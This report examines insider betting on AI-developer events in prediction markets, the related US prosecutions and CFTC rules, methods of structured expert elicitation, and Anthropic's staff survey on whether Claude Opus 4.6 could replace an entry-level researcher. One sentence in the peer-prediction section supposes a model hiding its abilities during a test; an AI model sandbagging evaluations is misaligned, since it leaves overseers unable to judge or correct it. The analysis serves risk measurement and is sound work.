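In the week before 11 December 2025, a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to the technology news site The Information. Their winnings averaged about $3,250, less than three days' pay for an engineer who earns $500,000 a year. Nobody has shown that the accounts' owners worked at OpenAI. An attentive outsider could have made the same bet, because reporters had written in early December that GPT-5.2 was due within days.

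The confirmed case became public in February 2026, when Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, had announced the dismissal to staff in an internal message. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders cannot tell what the bets were about, how early they were placed or whether they moved a price.

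According to the same report, Unusual Whales, a company that sells financial data, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, traders using 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, or about $23,800 per wallet. Another new wallet appeared in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Its owner bet that Altman would return, made over $16,000 and never bet from it again.

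Unusual Whales considered factors including each account's age, trading history and bet size. An insider might open a new account, place one large bet and then stop betting, but so might a gambler with a hunch. A better test would also count the new accounts that lost bets on the same events. If another 13 new accounts had staked as much on the browser being late, the 13 winners would look much less suspicious. The 13 winning wallets may also belong to fewer than 13 people.

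The table compares the cases, including the Google one. The notice shown is the longest anyone could have had by recognising the bets at once.

| Event | Money involved | Longest notice | What the bets could reveal | Evidence of an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's return to OpenAI, November 2023 | Profit of over $16,000 | 2–3 days | Who would run the company | Suspicious pattern |
| OpenAI's browser, October 2025 | $309,486 staked | 40 hours | Launch date | Suspicious pattern |
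| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Profit of over $13,000 | About a week | Launch date | Suspicious pattern |
| Google's list of top searches, December 2025 | $2.75 million staked, profit of $1.2 million | 50 days | Popular search terms | Criminal charges, not proven |
| Unknown event, reported February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's own finding |

Altman's return comes closest to a safety question, because it decided who would control a leading AI developer. But newspapers were already reporting talks about his return, and the bet didn't reveal why the board had removed him. A launch date matters a little for safety because developers usually publish a system card with test results when they release a new model. The date therefore indicates when outsiders will see those results, but not what they are.

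Insiders could bet only on the contracts that platforms offered, which were mostly about launches and rankings. The OpenAI cases are some evidence that a few people will break their employer's rules for modest sums, but no evidence about whether anyone would bet on a dangerous capability. Fewer people would know the answer to such a contract, and some of them might think it wrong to profit from it.

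### The Google case

The largest known case involves Google, an AI developer, but the bets were about search trends rather than AI capabilities. Each December, Google publishes Year in Search, a list of the people and topics whose searches stood out that year. Polymarket offered contracts on who would rank first. An account called AlphaRaccoon made a large profit when the results came out on 4 December 2025. Edelstein (2026), in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case*, writes that people asked that month whether the account's owner was a Google insider.

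On 27 May 2026, prosecutors unsealed charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo had access to an internal tool with a banner that read "Google Confidential". Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, he allegedly risked $2,754,092 on markets related to what he saw there and made about $1.2 million. The bets covered 25 possible outcomes, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). The government also alleges that he moved his winnings through a series of cryptocurrency transactions to hide where they came from.

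The best of Spagnuolo's alleged bets was a $381 stake on the singer D4vd. Prosecutors allege that he placed it three hours after looking at the internal data, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Engineer Used Confidential Search Data to Win $1.2 Million*. At the time, Polymarket traders gave D4vd almost no chance of being the most-searched person, but he came top.

It is odd that D4vd's price stayed near zero, because Google said Spagnuolo had used "a tool available to all employees" (The Block, *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data*). Thousands of people could apparently have looked up the answer. If even a few dozen had traded on it with serious money, the price could hardly have stayed so low. Most either did not think of it or decided it was not worth the risk. Far fewer people would be in a position to trade on a developer's secret test results.

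ABC7's *Google employee charged with fraud after D4vd search bet won $1M* reports that Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at his first appearance and that the court released him on a $2.25 million bond. On 2 September 2026, his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the charges. No ruling had been reported by early December, and no court has found him guilty.

### Finding insiders through their bets

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026) also searched all of Polymarket for signs of insider trading. It examined 78,496 "longshot" bets, defined as bets of more than $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less, made by 12,355 wallets.

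In April, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* used a similar measure and found that 14% of longshots won across Polymarket and 25% won in political markets. Bets at up to 35 cents can win that often by luck, so neither figure proves anything alone. The Collective also told US regulators that 52% of longshots on military and defence markets had won, which is harder to explain by luck. If all those bets had been the same size, they would have returned at least $1.49 for every $1 staked. However, many of them may concern the same few events, so a handful of surprises could account for some of the excess.

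The August study sorted the wallets into four groups.

| Group | Wallets | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Orcas | 556 | Bet on few markets and topics, and win more than 75% of their longshots |
| Whales | 3,278 | Bet often, on many markets |
| Bots | 760 | Appear to be at least partly automated |
| Small fish | 7,761 | Everyone else |

The Collective treats the Orcas as the most likely insiders, and the group includes most of the worst cases journalists had already found. But searching for wallets that win often will also turn up lucky ones. If each of the 12,355 wallets had placed two longshot bets, each with a 14% chance of winning, about 240 wallets would have won both by chance. The study also found that Orcas earned the highest returns, but this follows partly from how it defined them.

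Its finding about timing is better evidence, because timing was not part of the definition. In markets on major military events, Orcas consistently bet first, and Whales and Bots followed. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective thinks sophisticated traders watch the blockchain for bets that look like an insider's and copy them. Copying seems profitable, since Whales and Bots took most of the total profit. *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that 152 suspicious wallets made $8 million on military and defence markets, or about $53,000 each.

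The Collective warns that if traders can read insiders' bets in time to copy them, armies and intelligence agencies can read them too. A few large bets on a military strike could alert the country about to be attacked. Similarly, a market that revealed an AI developer's secret breakthrough to the public would reveal it to the developer's competitors and foreign governments at the same moment.

Identifying the person behind a wallet is much harder than noticing the bet. Polymarket's international platform does not ask customers to identify themselves, according to the Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. The money often passes through a company that pools the funds of thousands of customers, and only investigators with legal powers can find out whose it was. In the Google case, almost six months passed between the winning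 bets and the charges.

### What US law forbids

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets under the Commodity Exchange Act. Section 6(c)(1) of the Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibit fraud, which the government argues includes misappropriating information. A trader misappropriates information by using it for personal gain in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it. The information must also be non-public and material, meaning that it would affect the contract's price if people knew it.

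Whether a trade is legal depends more on the trader's duty than on the trader's information advantage. When the Commission adopted Rule 180.1 in 2011, it explained that people may still trade on private information that they hold lawfully. For example, a wheat farmer can sell futures after seeing that the harvest will be good, even though buyers have not seen the field.

Under the government's theory, an engineer who has seen a developer's test results commits fraud by buying contracts on its announcement. The results are confidential and would move the price, and the engineer's employment contract almost certainly forbids using them for private profit. An outsider who reaches the same conclusion from job adverts and published papers breaks no such duty. An engineer whose employer agreed to the bet in advance probably doesn't either, because the engineer has not deceived the employer. The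 platform's rules could still forbid the bet, and trading with permission could cause trouble under securities law if the news also affected the company's shares.

The government has added a charge of wire fraud, which does not depend on commodities law. But wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so prosecutors have to show that the secret was worth something to its owner. Debevoise notes that the complaint addresses this by alleging that Google could have lost readers, press coverage and advertising revenue if the search results had leaked early.

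Spagnuolo's lawyers dispute both charges with three arguments, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They do not flatly deny that he made money from Google's internal information.

- **The contracts were ordinary bets.** The government treats them as swaps, a type of financial contract that the Act covers. The lawyers reply that on this reading a charity raffle would be a swap too.
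- **US law does not apply.** Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen who was living in Zurich. He used Polymarket's international platform, which is closed to US customers and which a company apparently based in Panama runs.
- **The information had no commercial value to Google.**

An AI insider could not rely on all of these arguments even if they succeed. The Act's definition of a swap covers contracts on events with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. A leading developer's announcement that its models can automate research has far clearer consequences of that kind than a ranking of celebrities. The news would also be worth a great deal to the company. The argument about territory could matter more, since AI developers employ many people in London, Zurich and other cities outside the United States. Lawyers at Akin suggest in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider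 Trading Reach* that the case may clarify how far US agencies can police foreign trading.

Two other cases test the same theories. In April 2026, prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, with using secret information about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to win about $400,000 on Polymarket. He pleaded not guilty, as PBS's *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel* reports, and has asked the court to dismiss the charges. One issue, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case*, is whether confidential government information counts as property. If it does not, prosecutors would find it harder to use the wire fraud theory against an official who bets using what a developer has told a regulator.

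*KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, September 2026) describes a case at an accounting firm. Auditors see their clients' private figures much as outside evaluators see an AI developer's private test results. An evaluator who promised confidentiality and then bet on the findings would face the same legal risk as the developer's own staff.

### Bans by employers

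An employer can punish a bet without proving a crime. OpenAI prohibits staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, and Google called the alleged bets a serious breach of its policies. The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were extending their share-trading rules to prediction markets. Debevoise advises employers to include product launches, data releases and security incidents in their rules, and to keep records of who looks at sensitive data.

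Those records make it especially risky to bet on an insider-only question. The case against Spagnuolo relies heavily on the short gaps between looking at data and placing bets. If only five people have opened a file of test results and a large bet appears the same afternoon, the employer has only five suspects. Staff are therefore most likely to be caught when they bet on questions that the public has the fewest other ways to answer.

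### The Commission's new rules

Regulators had more reason to act as the markets grew. US prediction markets traded $120.7 billion in October 2026, up 64% from September, according to *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026). The CFTC's enforcement staff had already issued an advisory on 25 February. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (Kalbag, Hinkle and colleagues, 2026) discusses that advisory alongside illegal trading practices. In late 2026 the CFTC finished two sets of rules.

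The Commission approved the first set on 23 November. Its announcement, reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026), describes "an alternate framework for the reporting of data" on certain fully collateralised event contracts, in which traders deposit in advance the most they can lose. Since 2017 the exchanges had relied on temporary letters from the Commission's staff that excused them from reporting rules written for large banks.

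Gayed explains that the new Section 16.03(g) requires exchanges to send the Commission a file by 9 a.m. each day with every trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer. The file must also name anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least 10% of the financial interest in it, which makes it harder to bet through a friend. When the Commission proposed these fields in June, one reason it gave was to detect insider trading, according to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*.

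With these files, an investigator could quickly list everyone who works for a given AI developer and has bet on its next model. The rule does not forbid employees to bet, but those who do so on a US exchange could no longer count on being anonymous among millions of customers.

Exchanges must also publish the time, size and price of each trade as soon as practicable. They must tell the Commission the outcome of each contract, and the exact source they used to decide it, by noon on the next business day after it settles. On questions only insiders can answer, these rules would let outsiders see unusual trades as they happened and let regulators check disputed settlements.

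The rules take effect in stages. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) gives 29 January 2027 as the start date of the new reporting system. According to Gayed, the first duties begin 60 days after official publication and the identity files are due 12 months after publication, so the files should be due around the end of November 2027. They will cover exchanges registered in the United States, but the suspicious OpenAI bets and the Google bets were placed on Polymarket's international platform. The rule may therefore push insiders towards the platforms where investigators find it hardest to identify them.

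Some exchanges have moved sooner. By August 2026, according to Chepkova, Kalshi was checking where traders worked before letting them into selected markets.

On 4 December the Commission approved the second set of rules, "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations", which concern the contracts an exchange may offer. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that they amend Regulation 40.11 and add an appendix on contracts about listed activities. Gayed writes in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) that they replace blanket bans with a public-interest test. They take effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

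The list in the Commodity Exchange Act covers terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and anything illegal under federal or state law, and the Commission can add similar activities. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a law firm's guide to the June proposal, explains that the Commission must first ask whether a contract depends on an event and then whether it "involves" a listed activity. If it does, the Commission can prohibit it as contrary to the public interest.

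AI capabilities are not on the list, so a contract on whether a developer will announce that it has met its threshold for automated research should pass easily. A contract on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is less certain to pass, because making such a weapon is a crime and a terrorist might use it. An exchange could argue that the contract concerns a company's test, not an attack. Even a contract on whether California will fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework might count as involving unlawful activity. The Commission could still decide that such contracts serve the public, but an exchange would have to risk a refusal for a market that might attract few traders.

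### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

Hanson has long argued that a market meant to inform the public should let the best-informed people trade. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, made a similar point in late 2025, saying that his platform gives people a financial incentive to reveal what they know. On this view, people who read the price without trading gain far more than the losing traders lose.

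The OpenAI bets are weak support for this argument, because they gave onlookers only a few days' notice of products they would soon have read about anyway. But the benefit was small as much because of the contracts on offer as because of any weakness in the principle. Three months' warning that a developer had a model able to help build a weapon would be worth much more.

The most familiar objection to insider betting is that it is unfair. Spagnuolo's alleged profit came from people who did not know he could look up the answer. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) quotes the government's complaint on this point. A subsidised market maker would remove much of this objection, because a sponsor would knowingly pay the losses instead of the public.

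The breach of duty is harder to excuse. A developer's staff share test results expecting colleagues to keep them private. If a colleague might bet on the results, the people who run the tests have a reason to share them less widely. That could weaken internal safety reviews, which depend on staff seeing bad news about a model. An employee who thinks the public is in danger can report the problem, and whistleblower laws protect some such reports but not bets. A bettor has a reason to stay quiet until they have bought their contracts, which are cheapest while nobody else knows.

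Market prices can also leak secrets. If a company learns from a price of 90 cents that a rival has achieved something, it may spend more on trying to do the same, even though the price doesn't reveal how the rival did it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective concludes that neither restrictions on who may bet nor prosecutions will be enough, and that governments should ban the most vulnerable types of market outright. Its evidence is about war, where a few hours' warning can cost lives. For AI, the same ban would remove many of the contracts from which the public could learn something it cannot learn elsewhere.

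Some insiders can also change the result. In *Clase de la Cruz et al* (2026), a US case over baseball betting, prosecutors allege a scheme to rig pitches so that people who knew in advance could bet on them. The judge refused to dismiss the main conspiracy count, though the court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. An AI release manager who had bet on a launch by 30 June would similarly gain from cutting short a safety test that threatened the date. A launch contract can therefore give someone a reason to make a model less safe, even though it reveals little about safety.

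A narrower permission would meet several of these objections if the developer consented to the bets, a sponsor covered the losses, and anyone who runs the tests or sets the dates was barred from betting. But a developer has little reason to let its staff bet on whether it has missed a danger or is about to break a promise, and staff who bet without its consent risk losing their jobs and being prosecuted.

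## How does structured expert elicitation work?

A developer that would never let its staff bet on its test results might still let them answer questions about those results. Structured expert elicitation needs no traders, and a dozen participants are usually enough. Employees need their employer's permission to take part, because using confidential results to answer an outside survey may breach the same contract as using them to bet.

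Most versions derive from the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, described in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Participants answer alone, see the others' answers without names, and then answer again. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review, describes reduced social pressure as a major strength compared with other group methods. For example, a junior engineer can disagree with the head of research without either knowing whose answer the other gave.

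### From a question to a group estimate

The IDEA protocol is a modern form of Delphi, named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. It grew out of Australian government requests for better decisions on biosecurity, and researchers later tested it in the US intelligence tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the protocol did well against prediction markets in early studies.

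Organisers first choose the experts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends 10 to 20 people from varied backgrounds, though groups improve little beyond 6 to 12 members. Long experience and many publications are poor predictors of accuracy, so the main requirement is that each person understands the question. If only insiders can answer it, at least one member must also have seen the evidence. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) warns that volunteers may hold stronger opinions than people who decline, and advises organisers to record the reasons for refusing. At an AI developer, the people most worried about a model might be the most eager or the most afraid to take part.

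The organisers then define the quantity precisely enough that everyone estimates the same thing. For example, they might ask "Of 100 novices who use this model for eight weeks, how many would complete all three laboratory tasks?" rather than "How dangerous is this model?" Most people also find it easier to think about a number of novices than about a probability. At least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the wording.

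Each expert investigates the question and privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on either side. When the question asks for the probability of a single event, the protocol omits the confidence question, since few people can say how sure they are of a probability.

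Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the organisers rescale the ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 novices, with a range of 10 to 40 and 60% confidence. To turn this into an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives about 7 to 47. Hemming and colleagues report that experts are less overconfident when they have to state their own confidence.

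Next, the experts see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true value very high or very low. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and nobody has to agree. The experts then answer again in private, and the organisers usually average these second answers.

In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a group of experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first estimates averaged 10.16, although all but one were 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

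Discussion helps less when the best-informed person has promised to keep the evidence secret. An engineer may be free to say "60%" but not to explain why, so the others can't tell a well-founded estimate from a careless one. Code names also give an insider little protection, because if nine people answer about 10% and one answers 95%, everyone can guess who has seen the test results.

The procedure is also slow. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks to collect the estimates. A panel that began preparing only when a developer finished training a model might not report until after staff had begun to use the model widely.

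### Weighting experts by their record

An average gives every expert equal weight, even if some are much better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, known as the classical model, in the late 1980s. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Those who do well then get more weight on the real question.

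For each test question, an expert gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest. The calibration score measures how easily chance could explain a departure from that pattern. It is a p-value, as *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains. An expert with two true answers below the lowest value and two above the highest scores about 0.62. An expert with four on each side, a clear sign of overconfidence, scores about 0.006.

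An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's model also scores how informative the ranges are. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the organisers can give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so one or two experts often get most of the weight.

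In 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate on the test questions, according to Colson and Cooke in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. They also found that weighted combinations were, overall, more accurate and more informative than equal weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* covers the same 33 studies and reports that weighting outperformed equal weights in all but one.

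That comparison favours the method because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to grade the result. A fairer check sets the weights with some of the questions and grades the result on the rest. When researchers did this with forecasts of whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, the advantage of weighting shrank but did not disappear. An earlier critic had found no clear benefit in a small sample of studies, but later and larger checks have mostly favoured weighting. Cooke himself co-wrote some of this research. Weighting is also far from guaranteed to improve the forecast on any one question. But even organisers who use a plain average learn from the test questions whether to trust their panel.

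### When one expert knows something the others do not

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a developer's unreleased model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. They say 5%, 20% and 60%. The plain average is 28%.

Another method averages the odds, meaning the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". The three odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them together and taking the cube root gives 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 21%. Suppose, finally, that test questions have earned the experts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is then

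0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%

| Estimate | Probability | Brier score if the model has crossed (lower is better) | Brier score if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Performance weights | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Third expert alone | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If all three experts have read the same public reports and differ only in judgement, any of the combined figures is reasonable, and the weighted one is probably the best. But if the third expert has also seen the developer's unpublished test results, the best estimate is close to 60%, and every method of averaging loses most of what the panel was meant to find out. Performance weighting is the worst of these methods, because the test questions measured how well people judge uncertainty in general. An outside superforecaster could easily get a weight of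 0.6 while the engineer who ran the decisive test gets 0.1.

Averaging can also fail when each expert has different evidence. Suppose all three experts started from a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and each then saw the results of a separate test. To reach their present estimates, they must have multiplied those odds by 0.47, 2.25 and 13.5. If the tests are independent, someone who saw all three would multiply the odds by about 14.4 and arrive at 62%, higher than any individual estimate.

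Organisers should therefore ask what kind of evidence each expert has seen, and publish the individual estimates next to the combined one. Readers learn much more if they know that the only expert with access said 60% than if they see only the combined estimate of 15%.

### Paying for honest answers

An expert who knows the answer may not want to reveal it. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score gives some reason to be honest, and organisers can base payments on it. Suppose they pay each expert $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) once the answer is known. An employee who believes the chance is 60% expects to earn $760 by saying so and $510 by saying 10%, so lying has an expected cost of $250.

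Now suppose the employee sits on a panel of ten and owns $1 million of the company's shares, and that the share price falls by 0.01% for every percentage point the panel's published average rises. Saying 10% instead of 60% lowers that average by 5 points, which protects $500 of the employee's wealth, twice what the lie costs.

Small lies cost an employee even less, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the distance between the answer and the employee's true estimate. An employee who believes 60% but says 50% loses only $10 in expected payment and protects $100 in shares. In this example, the most profitable answer is 10%. The organisers would have to pay ten times as much to limit the understatement to 5 points. A larger panel or a calmer stock market would also reduce the incentive to lie.

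It is harder to correct for loyalty, which may lead some staff to give low estimates because they believe high ones would hurt colleagues or help a less careful competitor. Others may exaggerate because they want the public to take the danger seriously. Anonymity protects people who report bad news, but it also means that nobody's reputation suffers for a dishonest answer.

### When the answer never becomes public

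A scoring rule cannot reward forecasters until the question is resolved, which may never happen if the developer doesn't publish the evidence. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, avoids this problem by grading each person's answer against a colleague's.

Suppose two testers examine different parts of a model's results. Before looking, each thinks it equally likely that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, and each part of the results points to the truth 80% of the time. A tester whose part points to "yes" should expect the colleague's part to agree with a probability of

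0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The organisers treat a "yes" from this tester as a 68% forecast that the colleague will also say "yes", and a "no" as a 32% forecast. They grade that forecast with the Brier score and pay $1,000 × (1 − score), as before. If the colleague is honest, the tester expects $782 for a truthful "yes" and $653 for a false "no".

But if both testers agree to always say "no", each is certain to earn $898, which is more than honesty pays, and the organisers learn nothing. The testers don't need to make a deal if each expects the other to say "no" to protect the company.

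Peer prediction also requires the organisers to know the starting probability and the reliability of the evidence. Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, removed that requirement in 2004 with a method he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

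Suppose 100 employees say whether they think a model has crossed the threshold, and 40 say "yes". Those 40 predict on average that 35% of their colleagues will say "yes", while the other 60 predict 20%. The method combines all the predictions with a geometric mean, which gives 25% for "yes" and 74% for "no". Everyone receives the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share for their answer:

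- "Yes": ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47
- "No": ln(0.60/0.74) = −0.20

A further score rewards accurate predictions of the share of respondents who give each answer. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who leans towards "yes" will therefore expect others to underestimate how common "yes" is, and can expect the best score by answering "yes".

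Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose an answer. In the example, they would pick "yes" even though most employees said "no". The method suits questions where a minority is well informed, because people who know a secret usually also know that most others don't.

The guarantee of honesty holds only if there are many respondents, they start from the same beliefs and interpret evidence in the same way, and each expects the others to be honest. A handful of testers is too few, and even a group of 100 employees can defeat the method by colluding. Suppose 30 of the 40 who believe "yes" agree to say "no", while everyone's predictions stay the same. Only 10% now answer "yes", which scores −0.92, while "no" scores 0.20, so the method rewards the 30 who lied and penalises the ten who told the truth.

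Colleagues at an AI developer can talk to one another every day, and most of them own shares in it. They may also make the same honest mistake. If a model hides its abilities during a test, everyone who relies on that test will underestimate the model, and both methods will reward them for agreeing.

### An application to AI risk

The most developed use of elicitation on AI dangers comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies how to measure them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the harm from a type of attack by breaking it into parts:

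expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the damage roughly doubles, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Errors in estimating the factors multiply in the same way.

Experts estimate each part at about five levels of AI capability, which the researchers define with tasks from a public benchmark. A typical question asks how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest that its AI model could solve more than nine times out of ten.

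This design suits questions that only insiders can answer because outside experts can estimate in advance the risk each capability level would pose to the world. The developer then has to reveal only which level its model has reached, and anyone can look up the corresponding risk. The result still depends on an honest test of the model.

A small pilot showed how much the estimates can depend on who talks to whom. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. Seven experts estimated how that chance would change as AI solved harder hacking puzzles, but the researchers dropped the answers of two who had misread the question.

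The experts discussed the puzzles in two separate groups. For a puzzle that took the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, and the two in the other both gave 33%. One group thought that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help unskilled criminals, while the other thought that real malware was much messier than a puzzle. In the first group, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after hearing from colleagues who had estimated 55% and 60%. If the researchers had run only one group, its agreement would have looked like strong evidence.

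Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the full study in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. The panel covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The scenario had ten parts, each with five capability levels, so each expert faced up to 50 estimates. Experts gave a range and a written reason for each estimate, over two rounds. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

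The researchers gave every expert equal weight. A computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every part from that expert's ranges and calculated the damage. This kept each expert's assumptions together and preserved the experts' disagreement in the final result. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now.

To cover eight more scenarios, the researchers asked a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts. On the scenario that humans had also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and nobody knows whose estimates were more accurate.

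Twenty-two specialists met in 2026 to discuss the obstacles to such models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to give useful estimates. Generalist forecasters might fill some of the gap, although earlier panels' forecasts of AI progress are a reason for caution. Simulated experts are cheaper, but they come from the same kind of system whose dangers they are meant to estimate, and officials may not accept their answers.

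The workshop also found no good way to check the results. These catastrophes have not happened, so there is no record to compare the models with, and even data on ordinary cyberattacks are poor. Experiments can test single parts of a model, such as how much AI helps novice hackers.

Most models also treat their parts as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parts has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with ten parts has 45. Experts would struggle to estimate so many relationships, so a simpler model may be more reliable than a detailed one.

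Finally, each risk model covers only the scenarios somebody thought to include, so its total is probably too low. That matters little to a company deciding which defence to pay for first. But a regulator that mistook the total for the whole risk could approve an AI model it should have stopped.

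## What has been learned from asking lab staff directly?

AI developers already ask their own staff what their models can do, though much less carefully than in a formal elicitation. The best-documented case is a survey that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The answers of 16 employees were the main evidence that the model fell short of the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work.

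### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked its staff because its tests had stopped being informative. It wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research. In one test, models try to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version.

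Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This one deliberately included general research and infrastructure staff, although people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. Anthropic set no pass mark in advance, but it expected a model past the threshold to get many "yes" answers across most parts of the company.

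Eleven people said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several seemed to have contradicted themselves, for example by saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 out of 16.

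| Version of the result | "Yes" | "No" | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic's published result, after the follow-up | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| METR's corrected version | 0 | 15 | 1 |

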